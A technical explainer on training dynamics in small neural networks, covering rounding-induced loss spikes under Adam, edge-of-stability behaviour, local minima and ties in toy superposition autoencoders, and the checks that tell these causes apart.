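The paper prints epsilon under the square root, but the result is 4 × 10⁻⁴ only if epsilon is outside it, as in standard Adam. In the trained network, updates to the output layer averaged about 10⁻⁵ before the spike. At the spike they clustered around ±4 × 10⁻⁴, and the loss rose to about the level of random guessing.

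This match is weaker evidence for rounding than it appears. If the returning gradient is much larger than both epsilon and the earlier gradients, the step is close to

η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂)

which is 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ here, whatever the size of the gradient. Updates of this size show that a gradient came back suddenly, but not why it had disappeared. The calculation also fails to reproduce the quiet period. A steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would give steps of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, over twenty times the measured average.

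Hinge loss could also make gradients disappear and return, without any rounding error. The loss is zero for every example that the network classifies correctly by at least a fixed margin, so such an example has a gradient of exactly zero in any number format. The gradient returns when the example's margin falls below that value. The blog post *the slingshot helps with learning* reports slingshots in small networks trained with this loss.

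### Interventions on the spikes

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time.

| Change | Loss spikes |
|---|---|
| Compute only the loss in fp64 | None |
| Subtract the mean from each example's logit gradients | None |
| Raise Adam's epsilon to 10⁻⁶ | Fewer |
| Raise Adam's epsilon to 10⁻⁵ | None |
| Batch normalisation just before the output layer | None |
| Batch normalisation only in earlier layers | Still present |
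| Layer normalisation just before the output layer | Present, and sooner |
| Keep every logit within 100 of the largest | Still present |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence. In exact arithmetic, the gradients would already sum to zero, so subtracting their mean, which Liu and colleagues call zero-sum projection, would have no effect. In practice it removes the spikes, which shows that the nonzero sum is a necessary part of the cause.

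The normalisation results fit the same explanation. Batch normalisation subtracts the average over the batch, which removes h̄. Layer normalisation rescales each example separately, so the examples can still drift in a common direction. The last row rules out underflow, since wrong-class gradients become exactly zero only when logits differ by more than about 103. Raising epsilon is the least informative change, because it limits Adam's steps whatever causes the instability.

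ResNet18, an image classifier, was the only architecture tested that never had a slingshot. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how fast it learns. Exponential growth requires r to stay roughly constant. If r falls in proportion to 1/t, the product of the growth factors (1 + c/t) grows roughly as t^c, which is much slower than exponential. In ResNet18, r did fall quickly, while in three of the other architectures it levelled off or fell slowly before a spike. This explanation is plausible, but it explains only a single exception that they had already observed.

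The rounding error can also affect a run without causing a spike. Liu and colleagues trained another image classifier, VGG11, in batches of 256 images. After a million steps, about half of the examples had a loss of exactly zero, but there were no spikes because the other half kept Adam's running averages from decaying. The logits and the average activation still grew rapidly. Subtracting w̄ during training slowed this growth considerably.

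The average row, w̄, also explains why the language model's logits grew more with an fp64 loss. Uneven word frequencies make w̄ large even without rounding error, and w̄ reinforces the activations in its own direction. Rounding, by contrast, pushes w̄ and h̄ in opposite directions. Removing w̄ stabilised the language model's logits too.

### The corrected loss

Computing the loss in fp64 only moves the collapse threshold. Barron and colleagues removed it by rearranging the formula. If m is the logit margin, the gradient for the correct logit can take two forms that are equal in exact arithmetic:

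1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1 = −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Standard code uses the left-hand form, which gives a gradient of zero for the logits [18, 0, 0]. In the right-hand form the denominator still rounds to 1, but the numerator does not round to zero, so the code returns the correct gradient, −3.05 × 10⁻⁸. The corrected code computes the loss as log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), using a function designed for small values of e⁻ᵐ. With this code the slingshots disappeared, although the objective, optimiser and number format were unchanged.

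With the threshold gone, the researchers could see where the margin settles when training uses weight decay. AdamW stops moving a weight θ when the gradient step and the weight decay cancel:

g/(|g| + ε) + λθ = 0

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay. Once the gradient is much smaller than epsilon, the first term is about g/ε, so the two balance when |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. The gradient shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵐ. Ignoring a constant that depends on the weights, the margin therefore settles near

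m* ≈ log(1/ε)

With Adam's default epsilon of 10⁻⁸, the margin would settle at 18.4, just above the fp32 collapse threshold of 16.6, so training in fp32 with the usual settings hits the threshold shortly before the margin settles. With an epsilon of 10⁻⁷, the margin settles at about 16.1 and the standard loss does not spike. Without weight decay, nothing balances the gradient step and the margin keeps rising, which may be why Liu and colleagues still saw some spikes with an epsilon of 10⁻⁶.

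Barron and colleagues tested the prediction on a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay on half of the pairs for addition mod 31. The table gives the average test accuracy, with the final margin in brackets.

| Loss | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, bf16 | 93.3% (5.1) | 94.9% (5.6) | 94.2% (5.8) |
| Standard, fp32 | 94.3% (13.0) | 96.4% (15.1) | 96.5% (12.7) |
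| Standard, fp64 | 100.0% (17.9) | 100.0% (27.4) | 97.2% (30.1) |
| Corrected, bf16 | 100.0% (17.9) | 99.8% (27.4) | 98.9% (36.8) |
| Corrected, fp32 | 100.0% (17.9) | 99.6% (27.4) | 99.0% (36.8) |
| Corrected, fp64 | 100.0% (17.9) | 99.5% (27.4) | 99.0% (36.8) |
| Zero-sum projection, fp32 | 97.9% (17.0) | 48.9% (18.9) | 49.3% (18.9) |

With the corrected loss, the margin is nearly the same in every format and close to the predicted 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. The margins are clearer evidence than the accuracies, which vary by several points between seeds in many of the standard runs.

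The standard fp64 loss fails at an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁶. The predicted margin, log(1/ε), is then 36.8, just above the fp64 threshold of 36.7, so training runs into collapse again. Liu and colleagues had called reaching that threshold generally infeasible within normal training times, but with a small enough epsilon it took 10,000 passes through the data. An experimenter who uses fp64 as the reference should therefore check that log(1/ε) is well below 36.7.

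Zero-sum projection identifies the cause of the spikes by removing them, but it doesn't restore the lost gradient and is a poor way to train. For the logits [18, 0, 0], the collapsed gradients are 0, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸. Subtracting their mean gives the correct class a gradient of −1.02 × 10⁻⁸, a third of its true value. With 31 classes, it would get one thirty-first. The projection also reverses the gradient of any wrong class whose gradient is below the mean, so training raises logits that it should lower. With a small epsilon, Adam keeps taking large steps in these distorted directions, and test accuracy falls below 50%.

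### When spikes accompany better accuracy

In the experiments with weight decay, the repeated drops and rebounds were artefacts of rounding error, but the delayed generalisation (grokking) was real and did not depend on it. With the corrected loss, networks learned addition mod 31 faster on all five seeds and reached 100% test accuracy at the default epsilon, compared with 94% for the standard fp32 loss. Barron and colleagues also trained networks on three other modular tasks, including the addition mod 113 that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. On each task, networks trained with the corrected loss in fp32 matched those trained with the standard loss in fp64 and reached 100% test accuracy.

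Spikes can still coincide with progress. In Liu and colleagues' modular division experiment, test accuracy rose at each spike until it reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. They suggest that the spikes move the network away from its current solution and let training resume from a better point.

Barron and colleagues argue that whether spikes help or disrupt learning depends on what controls the size of the weights. Some networks have layer normalisation before the output layer and no weight decay. In these networks, doubling the weights before the normalisation leaves the output unchanged, but a step of a given size then turns the weights through only half the angle. Each spike makes the weights larger and so acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate, which often helps late in training. When weight decay already limits the weights, the spikes only disrupt learning.

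Without either form of control, one spike can cause a lasting drop in accuracy. Barron and colleagues trained a network on a² + b² mod 97 with an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁶. Test accuracy rose to 61% with both the standard and the corrected loss. The standard loss then reached the fp32 threshold at around step 1,250, and accuracy dropped to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

The learning-rate explanation does not cover every case, because Liu and colleagues switched off layer normalisation in their main division experiments and accuracy still rose at the spikes. One could test the explanation directly by training with the corrected loss and cutting the learning rate by hand at the steps where the spikes had occurred. If accuracy improved just as much, the spikes would have helped only by reducing the effective step size.

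### The curvature limit

Some spikes have nothing to do with rounding. Take a loss with a single weight, L = ½ax², where a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

The weight approaches zero only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which means that

a < 2/η

With a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the weight by −0.8 at each step, so the weight changes sign each time but shrinks. A learning rate of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is about six times as large as at the start.

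For a network with many weights, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, it climbed to the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later.

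On a true quadratic the run would have diverged. Instead the sharpness stayed close to 200 and the loss kept falling unevenly, a regime called the edge of stability. When the researchers reduced the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in another run, the sharpness immediately started rising towards the new limit of 300, so the learning rate had evidently been holding it down. A researcher who sees the sharpness level off should therefore compare it with 2/η before treating the plateau as a property of the solution.

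Adam has a similar limit. Ignore its rescaling for a moment and consider only its momentum. On the quadratic, the weight follows

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)a) xₜ − β₁xₜ₋₁

At the limit of stability, the weight flips sign at each step without growing or shrinking, so xₜ₊₁ and xₜ₋₁ both equal −xₜ. Substituting these gives

a = (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

which is 38/η for the usual β₁ of 0.9. Adam also divides each coordinate's step by √v + ε, so the relevant quantity is the curvature after the same division, called the preconditioned sharpness. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that it does settle near 38/η when each step uses the whole training set. The unscaled sharpness usually went on rising, because Adam compensated by increasing v. At very small learning rates the preconditioned sharpness sometimes settled below the limit.

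### Adam's slow second average

Under Adam, the loss can spike even when its curvature never changes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) minimised ½θ² with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. The curvature is 1, so Adam should become unstable once η/√v exceeds 38. With a learning rate η of 0.001, this happens when √v falls below about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The gradient equals θ, so the gradient and v shrink as the weight approaches zero, and Adam will cross this threshold unless epsilon is large enough to prevent it. In the experiments, the loss fell smoothly and then spiked when η/√v was close to 38, whatever the learning rate.

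A small overshoot would correct itself if v responded quickly. In one run the gradient started to grow when the spike began at step 782, but v kept shrinking until step 845. At β₂ = 0.99 each new squared gradient contributes only 1% to v, so √v fell by about 0.5% a step while the gradient was still small compared with it. Adam's steps therefore grew relative to the gradient when smaller steps were needed. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradient closely, and the run settled into small oscillations without spikes.

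Bai and colleagues prove that this cycle occurs on the quadratic when β₁ is zero, assuming exact arithmetic and a starting point not too close to the minimum. The proof doesn't extend to networks, but they observed the same sequence in a small network fitting a function and in transformers with up to 187 million parameters. Lowering β₂ made the spikes less frequent. In the small network, raising epsilon to 0.1 when the instability began prevented the spike, so a larger epsilon suppresses both this kind of spike and the kind caused by rounding.

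High sharpness alone is a poor predictor of when a spike will start, because the gradient may barely point in the sharpest direction. For a step of gradient descent, the change in the loss is approximately

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. The loss rises when the curvature along the gradient, gᵀHg/‖g‖², exceeds 2/η. Bai and colleagues define a similar measure for Adam. In one network the preconditioned sharpness was above its limit at ten points in training, but there were only seven spikes, all at times when the curvature along the gradient was also too high. Measuring this curvature in a toy network takes two extra gradient calculations, one slightly ahead of the current weights and one slightly behind.

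Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, use a closely related measure, the active curvature, scaled so that the limit is always 2. When it is below 2, the gradients shrink, v decays and the active curvature rises. When it is well above 2, the gradients usually grow, which increases v and brings the active curvature back down. It stayed near 2 in several kinds of network trained at the edge of stability, even where the preconditioned sharpness was far higher.

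At an active curvature of 2, a step without momentum multiplies the weight by 1 − 2 = −1. Successive gradients should therefore point in nearly opposite directions, and Fong and Yang observed this repeatedly in models from small fully connected networks to a medium-sized GPT-2. Averaging the weights over many steps cancelled much of the oscillation and gave smoother, lower loss curves.

### Label smoothing and a narrow network

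Liu and colleagues argue that slingshots cannot be an edge-of-stability effect because cross-entropy flattens as predictions become confident. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of either class, and this is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ at the fp32 collapse threshold. They also prove that the sharpness of the whole network tends to zero as its predictions approach certainty.

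This argument is incomplete for Adam, which divides the curvature by √v + ε. As v decays, the divisor can fall to 10⁻⁸. With a learning rate of 0.001, stability is then guaranteed only if the unscaled sharpness is below 38,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴. The activations in their experiments had a norm of around 100, so near the threshold the sharpness of the output layer could be about 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 100² = 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is not safely below this limit. This may also be why Thilak and colleagues measured a peak in curvature at each slingshot, and such a peak doesn't rule out rounding as the cause.

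Better evidence comes from a network with hidden layers only 20 neurons wide. Its loss spiked both early and late in training in fp32, but only the early spikes remained in fp64. Changing the precision therefore separated the two kinds of instability within the fp32 run.

With label smoothing that sets the correct class's target to 0.9, the best margin is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, far too small for collapse in fp32. However, the second derivative of the loss stays near 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 instead of vanishing. In these runs the slingshots disappeared, but new spikes appeared, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the edge of stability. A researcher who used label smoothing to test for rounding would still see spikes and could wrongly conclude that rounding had not caused the original ones.

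### Measurements that separate the causes

Two quick checks on the original run usually narrow down the cause of a spike. One is to measure the share of training examples whose loss is exactly zero just before the spike, and the other is to plot the gradient and √v at every step around it. If rounding is responsible, the gradient is close to zero and then jumps within a step or so. In the instability that Bai and colleagues describe, the gradient grows over dozens of steps while √v is still falling.

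| Measurement | Rounding in the loss | Instability in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with a loss of exactly zero before the spike | Nearly all | Possibly none |
| Sum of an example's logit gradients, relative to their size | Clearly above zero | Close to zero |
| Average output row and average activation | Grow rapidly in opposite directions | No reason to do so |
| Full-batch gradients at successive steps | Should mostly agree before the spike | Often reverse |
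| Training again with the corrected loss | Spikes disappear | Spikes remain |
| Lowering β₂ to 0.9 | Spikes remain | Fewer or smaller spikes |
| Raising epsilon | Spikes disappear | Spikes disappear |

The entry on agreeing gradients is a prediction, not a published measurement. It follows from the mechanism, in which the drift has a constant direction. The entries on β₂ come from different networks. Liu and colleagues still saw jumps in update size at β₂ = 0.9, while Bai and colleagues reduced the spikes in a transformer by retraining it with that value.

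The run with the corrected loss should start from the original random weights. Switching to the corrected loss shortly before an expected spike would restore all the missing gradients at once, while Adam's averages were still tiny. That could cause a spike by itself.

Networks trained on squared error, such as the ReLU autoencoder, have no softmax in their loss and cannot collapse in this way. If their feature directions change suddenly, the experimenter can go straight to checking the curvature along the gradient and the behaviour of v. Lowering β₂ or the learning rate then shows whether the new arrangement still appears when training is stable. The same approach works for a jump in test accuracy. In the weight-decay experiments of Barron and colleagues, accuracy still rose once the spikes were gone, so the spikes could not have caused the network to learn addition.

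## Checking whether training reached the best solution

A loss curve can level off smoothly even though training has not found the best solution. The network may have stalled on a flat stretch that it would leave if training continued. It may also have reached a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. Or several arrangements of the features may have exactly the same loss, in which case the starting weights determine which one appears. In each case, the trained network has a definite geometry, which a researcher can easily mistake for the one best suited to the task.

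### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues used the smallest ReLU autoencoder, with two features and one hidden dimension, to map how sparsity and importance affect superposition. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. For comparison, they calculated the loss of three natural solutions: W = [1, 0], which keeps only the first feature; W = [0, 1], which keeps only the second; and W = [1, −1], which stores both in opposite directions.

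Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced these experiments. In a comment published with the paper, he calculated the expected loss for every pair of weights, leaving out the offsets. To remove the ReLU, he integrated only over the inputs that make its argument positive. At some settings the loss surface had two minima, not counting the mirror images produced by flipping the signs of both weights.

McGrath also found a fourth solution, which he called the "confused feature" solution, when the inputs were dense and both features were important. Both weights are close to 1/√2, or 0.71, so the network outputs the average of the two inputs for both features. He also reported that the best minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction (the set of starting points that lead to it) than a worse one.

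For example, suppose both features are equally important and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. With W = [1, −1], errors occur only when both features are active, and the expected loss is p²/3. The confused solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, and keeping one feature has a loss of p/3. At p = 0.5, the best version of each solution is as follows.

| Solution | Weights | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
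| Opposite directions | 1.05, −1.05 | 0.081 |
| Confused | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.104 |
| One feature only | 1, 0 | 0.167 |

The confused solution is the better of the first two only when p exceeds about 0.58, but most starting points lead to it even at p = 0.5. Suppose the first weight is between 0 and 1 and the second is close to zero. The inputs are independent but never negative, so their product is positive on average, and gradient descent pushes the second weight towards the sign of the first. Two small weights that start with the same sign therefore keep it, and gradient descent with small steps takes them to the confused solution. That accounts for half of all random starts. Some starts with opposite signs end there too, because the gradient pushes the smaller weight through zero. A researcher who trained many of these networks and reported the most common result would report a solution whose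 loss is 28% above the best.

McGrath's surfaces leave out the offsets, so they don't describe the exact network that Elhage and colleagues trained. With trainable offsets and equally important features, the confused solution is no longer a minimum. The network can turn its direction slightly and adjust the offsets without increasing the error. One offset then becomes negative, and the ReLU removes the error that offset would otherwise cause on empty inputs, so the loss falls. The network with offsets may still have other local minima.

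In their reply, Elhage and colleagues called the calculation fascinating and the observation about local minima very interesting. They said they had not realised that the confused solution could occur without correlated features. McGrath had suggested that hopping between minima might explain the sudden jumps in feature geometry during training. But gradient descent with small steps cannot leave a true local minimum without noise, so a jump may instead mean that training had slowed somewhere that was not a minimum.

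### Polygons and plateaus

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, examined such pauses in a ReLU autoencoder with six features and two hidden dimensions. Only one feature is active at a time, which allowed them to derive an exact formula for the loss. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points, meaning that the gradient there is zero. Their formula gives these values:

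| Solution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Square, with two features dropped | 0.1111 |
| Pentagon, with one feature dropped | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with a constant output for the dropped feature | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 |

One set of runs started close to a square and trained for 4,500 passes through 1,000 examples. The loss stayed level while the weights were near one critical point, dropped suddenly, then levelled off near another. One sequence went from a square to a pentagon and then to a pentagon with a constant output for the sixth feature, so a researcher who stopped during the first plateau would have reported a square.

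No run went from a pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon's loss is 22% below that of the better pentagon. Chen and colleagues also sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, which favours weights that explain the data well. With more than about 700 examples, most samples were hexagons. So gradient descent rarely or never gets from a pentagon to a better solution that sampling can find. We can't estimate from these runs how often an ordinary network would stop at a pentagon, because Chen and colleagues started them near squares or from posterior samples instead of from the usual random weights.

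Training can plateau near a critical point where the loss still has a downhill direction, because gradient descent can take many steps to move away along that direction. Suppose the curvature in that direction is −0.1, the learning rate is 0.001 and the weights start 10⁻⁶ away from the critical point along it. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies that distance by 1.0001, so it takes about 115,000 steps to reach 0.1. The gradient at the start is only 10⁻⁷, so training appears to have converged.

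In the pentagon that drops a feature, part of the loss surface is flat. The sixth feature has a negative offset, so its output is zero for every input and a small change to the offset has no effect. Raising the offset above zero would lower the loss, with the best value at 1/12, but gradient descent does not do this because the gradient with respect to the offset is zero.

### Ties under squared error

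In a 2026 LessWrong post, Linda and Phil studied networks in which the loss may not favour any arrangement. An encoder E compresses T features into D dimensions and a decoder R expands them back to T, with no ReLU and no offsets. In most of the experiments, exactly one feature is active, with a value of 1. The T possible inputs are then the columns of the identity matrix I, and the total squared error is ‖RE − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of RE − I.

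Every row of RE is a combination of the D rows of E. If those rows are independent, the closest such matrix to I is the projection P onto the space they span. The decoder that produces it is the pseudoinverse of E:

R = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹

The remaining error is

‖I − P‖² = T − D

because I − P is a projection onto the other T − D dimensions, and the squared entries of a projection add up to its dimension. The result doesn't depend on E. With three features and two dimensions, the total is 1, so the mean over the nine outputs is 1/9 for every encoder that uses both dimensions.

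Linda and Phil calculated that an equilateral triangle and a tetrahedron do no better than arrangements at right angles. They suspected that all full-rank encoders tie when one feature is active, and the pseudoinverse argument confirms this. The fourth-power (L4) loss breaks the tie. This loss also produced computation in superposition in the modified compressed computation model.

| Three features in two dimensions | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
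|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangle | 1 | 1/9 |
| Two features share a direction, the third is at right angles | 1 | 1/4 |
| Two features at right angles, the third dropped | 1 | 1 |

Linda and Phil trained networks with four losses on three, four or five features in two dimensions, running each setting five times. Under squared error with one active feature, the arrangements varied from run to run with no clear pattern, and some features lay almost on top of each other. The L4 loss spread the features out, avoiding both small angles and opposite directions. Cross-entropy gave the clearest superposition. Binary cross-entropy, which treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question, spread out three features, but with four or five features the networks kept only two. When two features were active at once, all four losses gave less regular results.

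Five runs are enough to show that the squared-error geometry varies, but too few to rule out rarer solutions. If training reaches a solution 45% of the time, five runs still have a 5% chance of missing it.

Since different geometries give the same loss, the one a run reaches depends on the initial weights and the path that training takes from them. In gradient descent with very small steps, the matrix RᵀR − EEᵀ never changes, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) explain in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*. If both sets of weights start near zero, this difference stays close to zero. Substituting the pseudoinverse for R then gives EEᵀ = I. The columns of E therefore form a tight frame, a set of vectors for which EEᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Three features arranged as an equilateral triangle form a tight frame, but so do two perpendicular features of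 equal length with a third at zero. A researcher could find a tight frame in every run and attribute it to the task, when small initial weights are enough to produce it.

Random batches can also move a network between solutions with equal loss. In the linear autoencoders of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, the decoder weights slowly grew relative to the encoder weights while the network's output stayed essentially the same. With learning rate η and batch size B, this drift takes about B/η² steps, whereas the network settles into a solution in about 1/η steps. For η = 0.01 and B = 10, that is 100,000 steps compared with 100. Weights can therefore keep moving after the network has stopped learning. In these autoencoders, the growth stopped only when the curvature of the loss reached the limit set by the learning rate.

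Equally good solutions also complicate comparisons between networks. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) notes that multiplying one layer of a deep linear network by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. This changes the hidden activations, so two equally good networks can have dissimilar internal representations.

Linda and Phil go too far in calling squared error unusually bad for any toy model of superposition. A ReLU on the output removes negative interference, so with one active feature an equilateral triangle has no error, while dropping a feature still gives an error of 1. Some solutions still tie, because any three unit vectors at least 90° apart also have no error, but they can differ on inputs with two active features. If the features are uniform between 0 and 1 and there are no offsets, the average squared error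 on these inputs is 0.125 for the equilateral triangle and 0.111 for a less symmetrical arrangement, an opposite pair with the third feature at right angles.

### Running the checks

Retraining from many seeds is the best place to start, because the pattern of final losses usually suggests which problem the experimenter has.

| Check | Unfinished training | Worse local minimum | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
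| Final losses over many seeds | Spread out or in steps | A few separate values | One value |
| Geometry over many seeds | Changes as the loss falls | Differs between loss values | Varies at the same loss |
| Longer training | Loss falls | Loss stays the same | Loss stays the same, weights may drift |
| Lowest curvature | Negative or close to zero | Positive, apart from symmetries | Zero along the tie |
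| Starting from a rival solution | Rival has a lower loss | Rival has a lower loss | Rival has the same loss |

One check is to train from many random seeds and rank the runs by their loss on the same large sample, or by an exact formula for the loss if there is one, because the loss on the last training batch is too noisy. For the ReLU autoencoder, the comparison should use WᵀW instead of W, since rotating the hidden layer changes W but not the output. If each run has a 5% chance of finding the best solution, 59 runs give a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

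Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each example of a five-neuron model with a ReLU on its hidden layer, and displayed the one with the lowest loss. They also needed several attempts per setting for autoencoders with two hidden dimensions, which they found much harder to train than those with three. Choosing the best run is the right way to look for the optimal solution, but showing what training normally produces requires the distribution of results across all runs, so a report should give both. Averaging the weights or geometry across runs is risky, because the average of two solutions may not be a solution.

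**Longer runs and a lower learning rate.** With random batches and a constant learning rate η, the weights keep fluctuating around a minimum. For a single weight with quadratic loss and gradient noise of variance σ², this adds about ησ²/4 to the loss. Dividing the learning rate by ten divides this excess by ten, which makes it easier to distinguish solutions with similar losses.

However, lowering the learning rate too early can leave a network stuck on a plateau. In the example with a curvature of −0.1, a tenfold cut would lengthen the escape from about 115,000 steps to more than a million. It is safer to train for a long time at the normal rate and then reduce it. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, later reported that longer training seemed to give cleaner geometry, so a network with an irregular shape may just need more training.

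**Gradient and curvature.** The gradient should be computed on the whole dataset, and a small gradient is necessary but not enough to show that training reached the best solution. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), the loss of a two-neuron network has several kinds of stationary point besides the best solution. The paper proves that, for a range of target angles and with both neurons' weights nonzero, each of these points has a direction of negative curvature. The gradient is zero there, but checking the curvature would reveal that the loss can still fall.

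The six-feature autoencoder has 12 weights and six offsets, so its full matrix of second derivatives is only 18 by 18. A negative eigenvalue means training has not reached a minimum. At least one eigenvalue should be zero, because rotating the hidden layer leaves the loss unchanged.

The corner in the ReLU can make second derivatives unreliable. The squares in Chen and colleagues' experiments, for instance, lie exactly where the formula for the loss changes. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) avoids the problem by adding small random changes to the weights, with 20 different seeds, and measuring how the loss changes. An experimenter can also resume training from each altered copy and see whether it returns to the original solution. The same paper found that bad solutions became unstable when the network had at least one neuron more than the task required. Slightly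 widening the network is therefore another way to test for a bad minimum, although the wider network may have a different optimum.

Measurements near the current weights cannot reveal a better solution far away, so the experimenter should try to construct one by hand. For the six-feature task, the hexagon has arrows of length 1.3205 spaced 60° apart and an offset of −0.618 for every feature, which gives a loss of 0.0482. If training ends at 0.0618, the optimiser has missed a better solution, and the task evidently doesn't favour pentagons. A trained network that beats the hand-built solution may still not be optimal, because the hand-built solution only shows that the loss can go at least that low.

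The experimenter can test a rival solution by loading its weights, adding a little noise and training on the same data. Chen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to their square solutions. If the rival keeps its shape and has a lower loss, the original result depended on where training started. If it turns into the original shape, the original finding has more support. Adam needs a reduced learning rate for this test, because its full-sized first step could move the network out of a narrow basin.

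### When the regular shape is the best one

Some regular shapes survive these checks because they really are optimal. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) studies modular arithmetic with K classes as points on a circle, at angles θ₁ to θ_K, and minimises

Σₖ log(1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ exp((cos(θₖ − θⱼ) − 1)/τ))

where τ is a positive constant. This is the cross-entropy when each logit is the cosine of the angle between two points, divided by τ. The paper proves that the regular polygon with K corners is the only minimum, apart from rotations. Finding evenly spaced points in this setting is therefore no reason for suspicion. But the proof places the points on a circle from the outset, so it doesn't explain why a network would use a circle.

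*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) proves a similar result for cross-entropy in higher dimensions. For n vectors in d dimensions, in the range the theorem covers, the minimisers consist of n − d regular simplices at right angles to one another. The smallest simplices are an opposite pair, a triangle and a tetrahedron. For example, five vectors in three dimensions form a triangle and a perpendicular pair. Elhage and colleagues found the same combination under squared error, with feature scores of 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair, although they might have expected 3/5 for all five.

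Other theory supports the weaker claim that regular shapes work well. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, consider tight frames of unit vectors in which every pair has the same overlap, up to sign. They prove that, with suitable offsets, a ReLU autoencoder built from such a frame can identify exactly which features are active, as long as at most order √d are active at once. The proof assumes that all inputs are 0 or 1, and it does not cover whether training would find the frame.

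Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, come closer to trained networks. They ran 3,200 ReLU autoencoders with 1,024 features each and added up the features' dimensionality scores, Dᵢ. In every run, the total was close to the number of hidden dimensions. They proved that when the total equals that number, the features divide into groups at right angles to one another, each forming a tight frame. This helps explain why the scores cluster at simple fractions, since k equal features sharing d dimensions score d/k each.

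A full total does not show that training reached the best solution. In two dimensions, a square, a pentagon and a hexagon all have a total of 2 (4 × 1/2, 5 × 2/5 and 6 × 1/3), but their losses in the six-feature task range from 0.111 to 0.048.

Ivanov and colleagues also proved that, when all features are equally sparse, sufficiently symmetrical tight frames are fixed points in the limited sense that gradient descent does not move features from one group to another, although the vectors can still change in size. The theorem does not show that a disturbed network returns to the frame, and they only hypothesise that the frames are stable under gradient descent. An experimenter can test this hypothesis for a particular network by disturbing the weights and resuming training.

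The best shape also depends on the data and the width of the network. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained ReLU autoencoders on correlated features. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the features lay on a circle, and with six or more they formed opposite pairs. So a change of shape between two experiments may not be a training failure, and a hand-built solution is a fair comparison only if it suits the same data and width.

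## Testing whether the optimiser imposed the pattern

If rotating a hidden layer leaves a network's output unchanged, every rotated copy of a solution has the same loss, but the optimiser may still favour some copies. The best-studied case is in language models, where a few coordinates carry far larger values than the rest although the architecture gives no coordinate a special role. Researchers have traced much of this pattern to Adam, but part of it remains unexplained.

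### Coordinates that should not matter

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of d numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer multiplies the list by one matrix to read from it, computes something, and multiplies the result by another matrix before adding it back. Now take any rotation matrix R and multiply every writing matrix by R and every reading matrix by Rᵀ. Wherever a layer with reading matrix A reads the list x, the two cancel:

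(ARᵀ)(Rx) = Ax

The network computes the same function in completely different coordinates, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with single coordinates. With d coordinates, a feature pointing in a random direction has about 1/√d of its length along each one, or 2.8% when d is 1,280.

Tim Dettmers reported coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other in large transformers. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) later found a similar pattern in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in the test batch.

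To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured the kurtosis of each token's activations:

K = mean of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²]²

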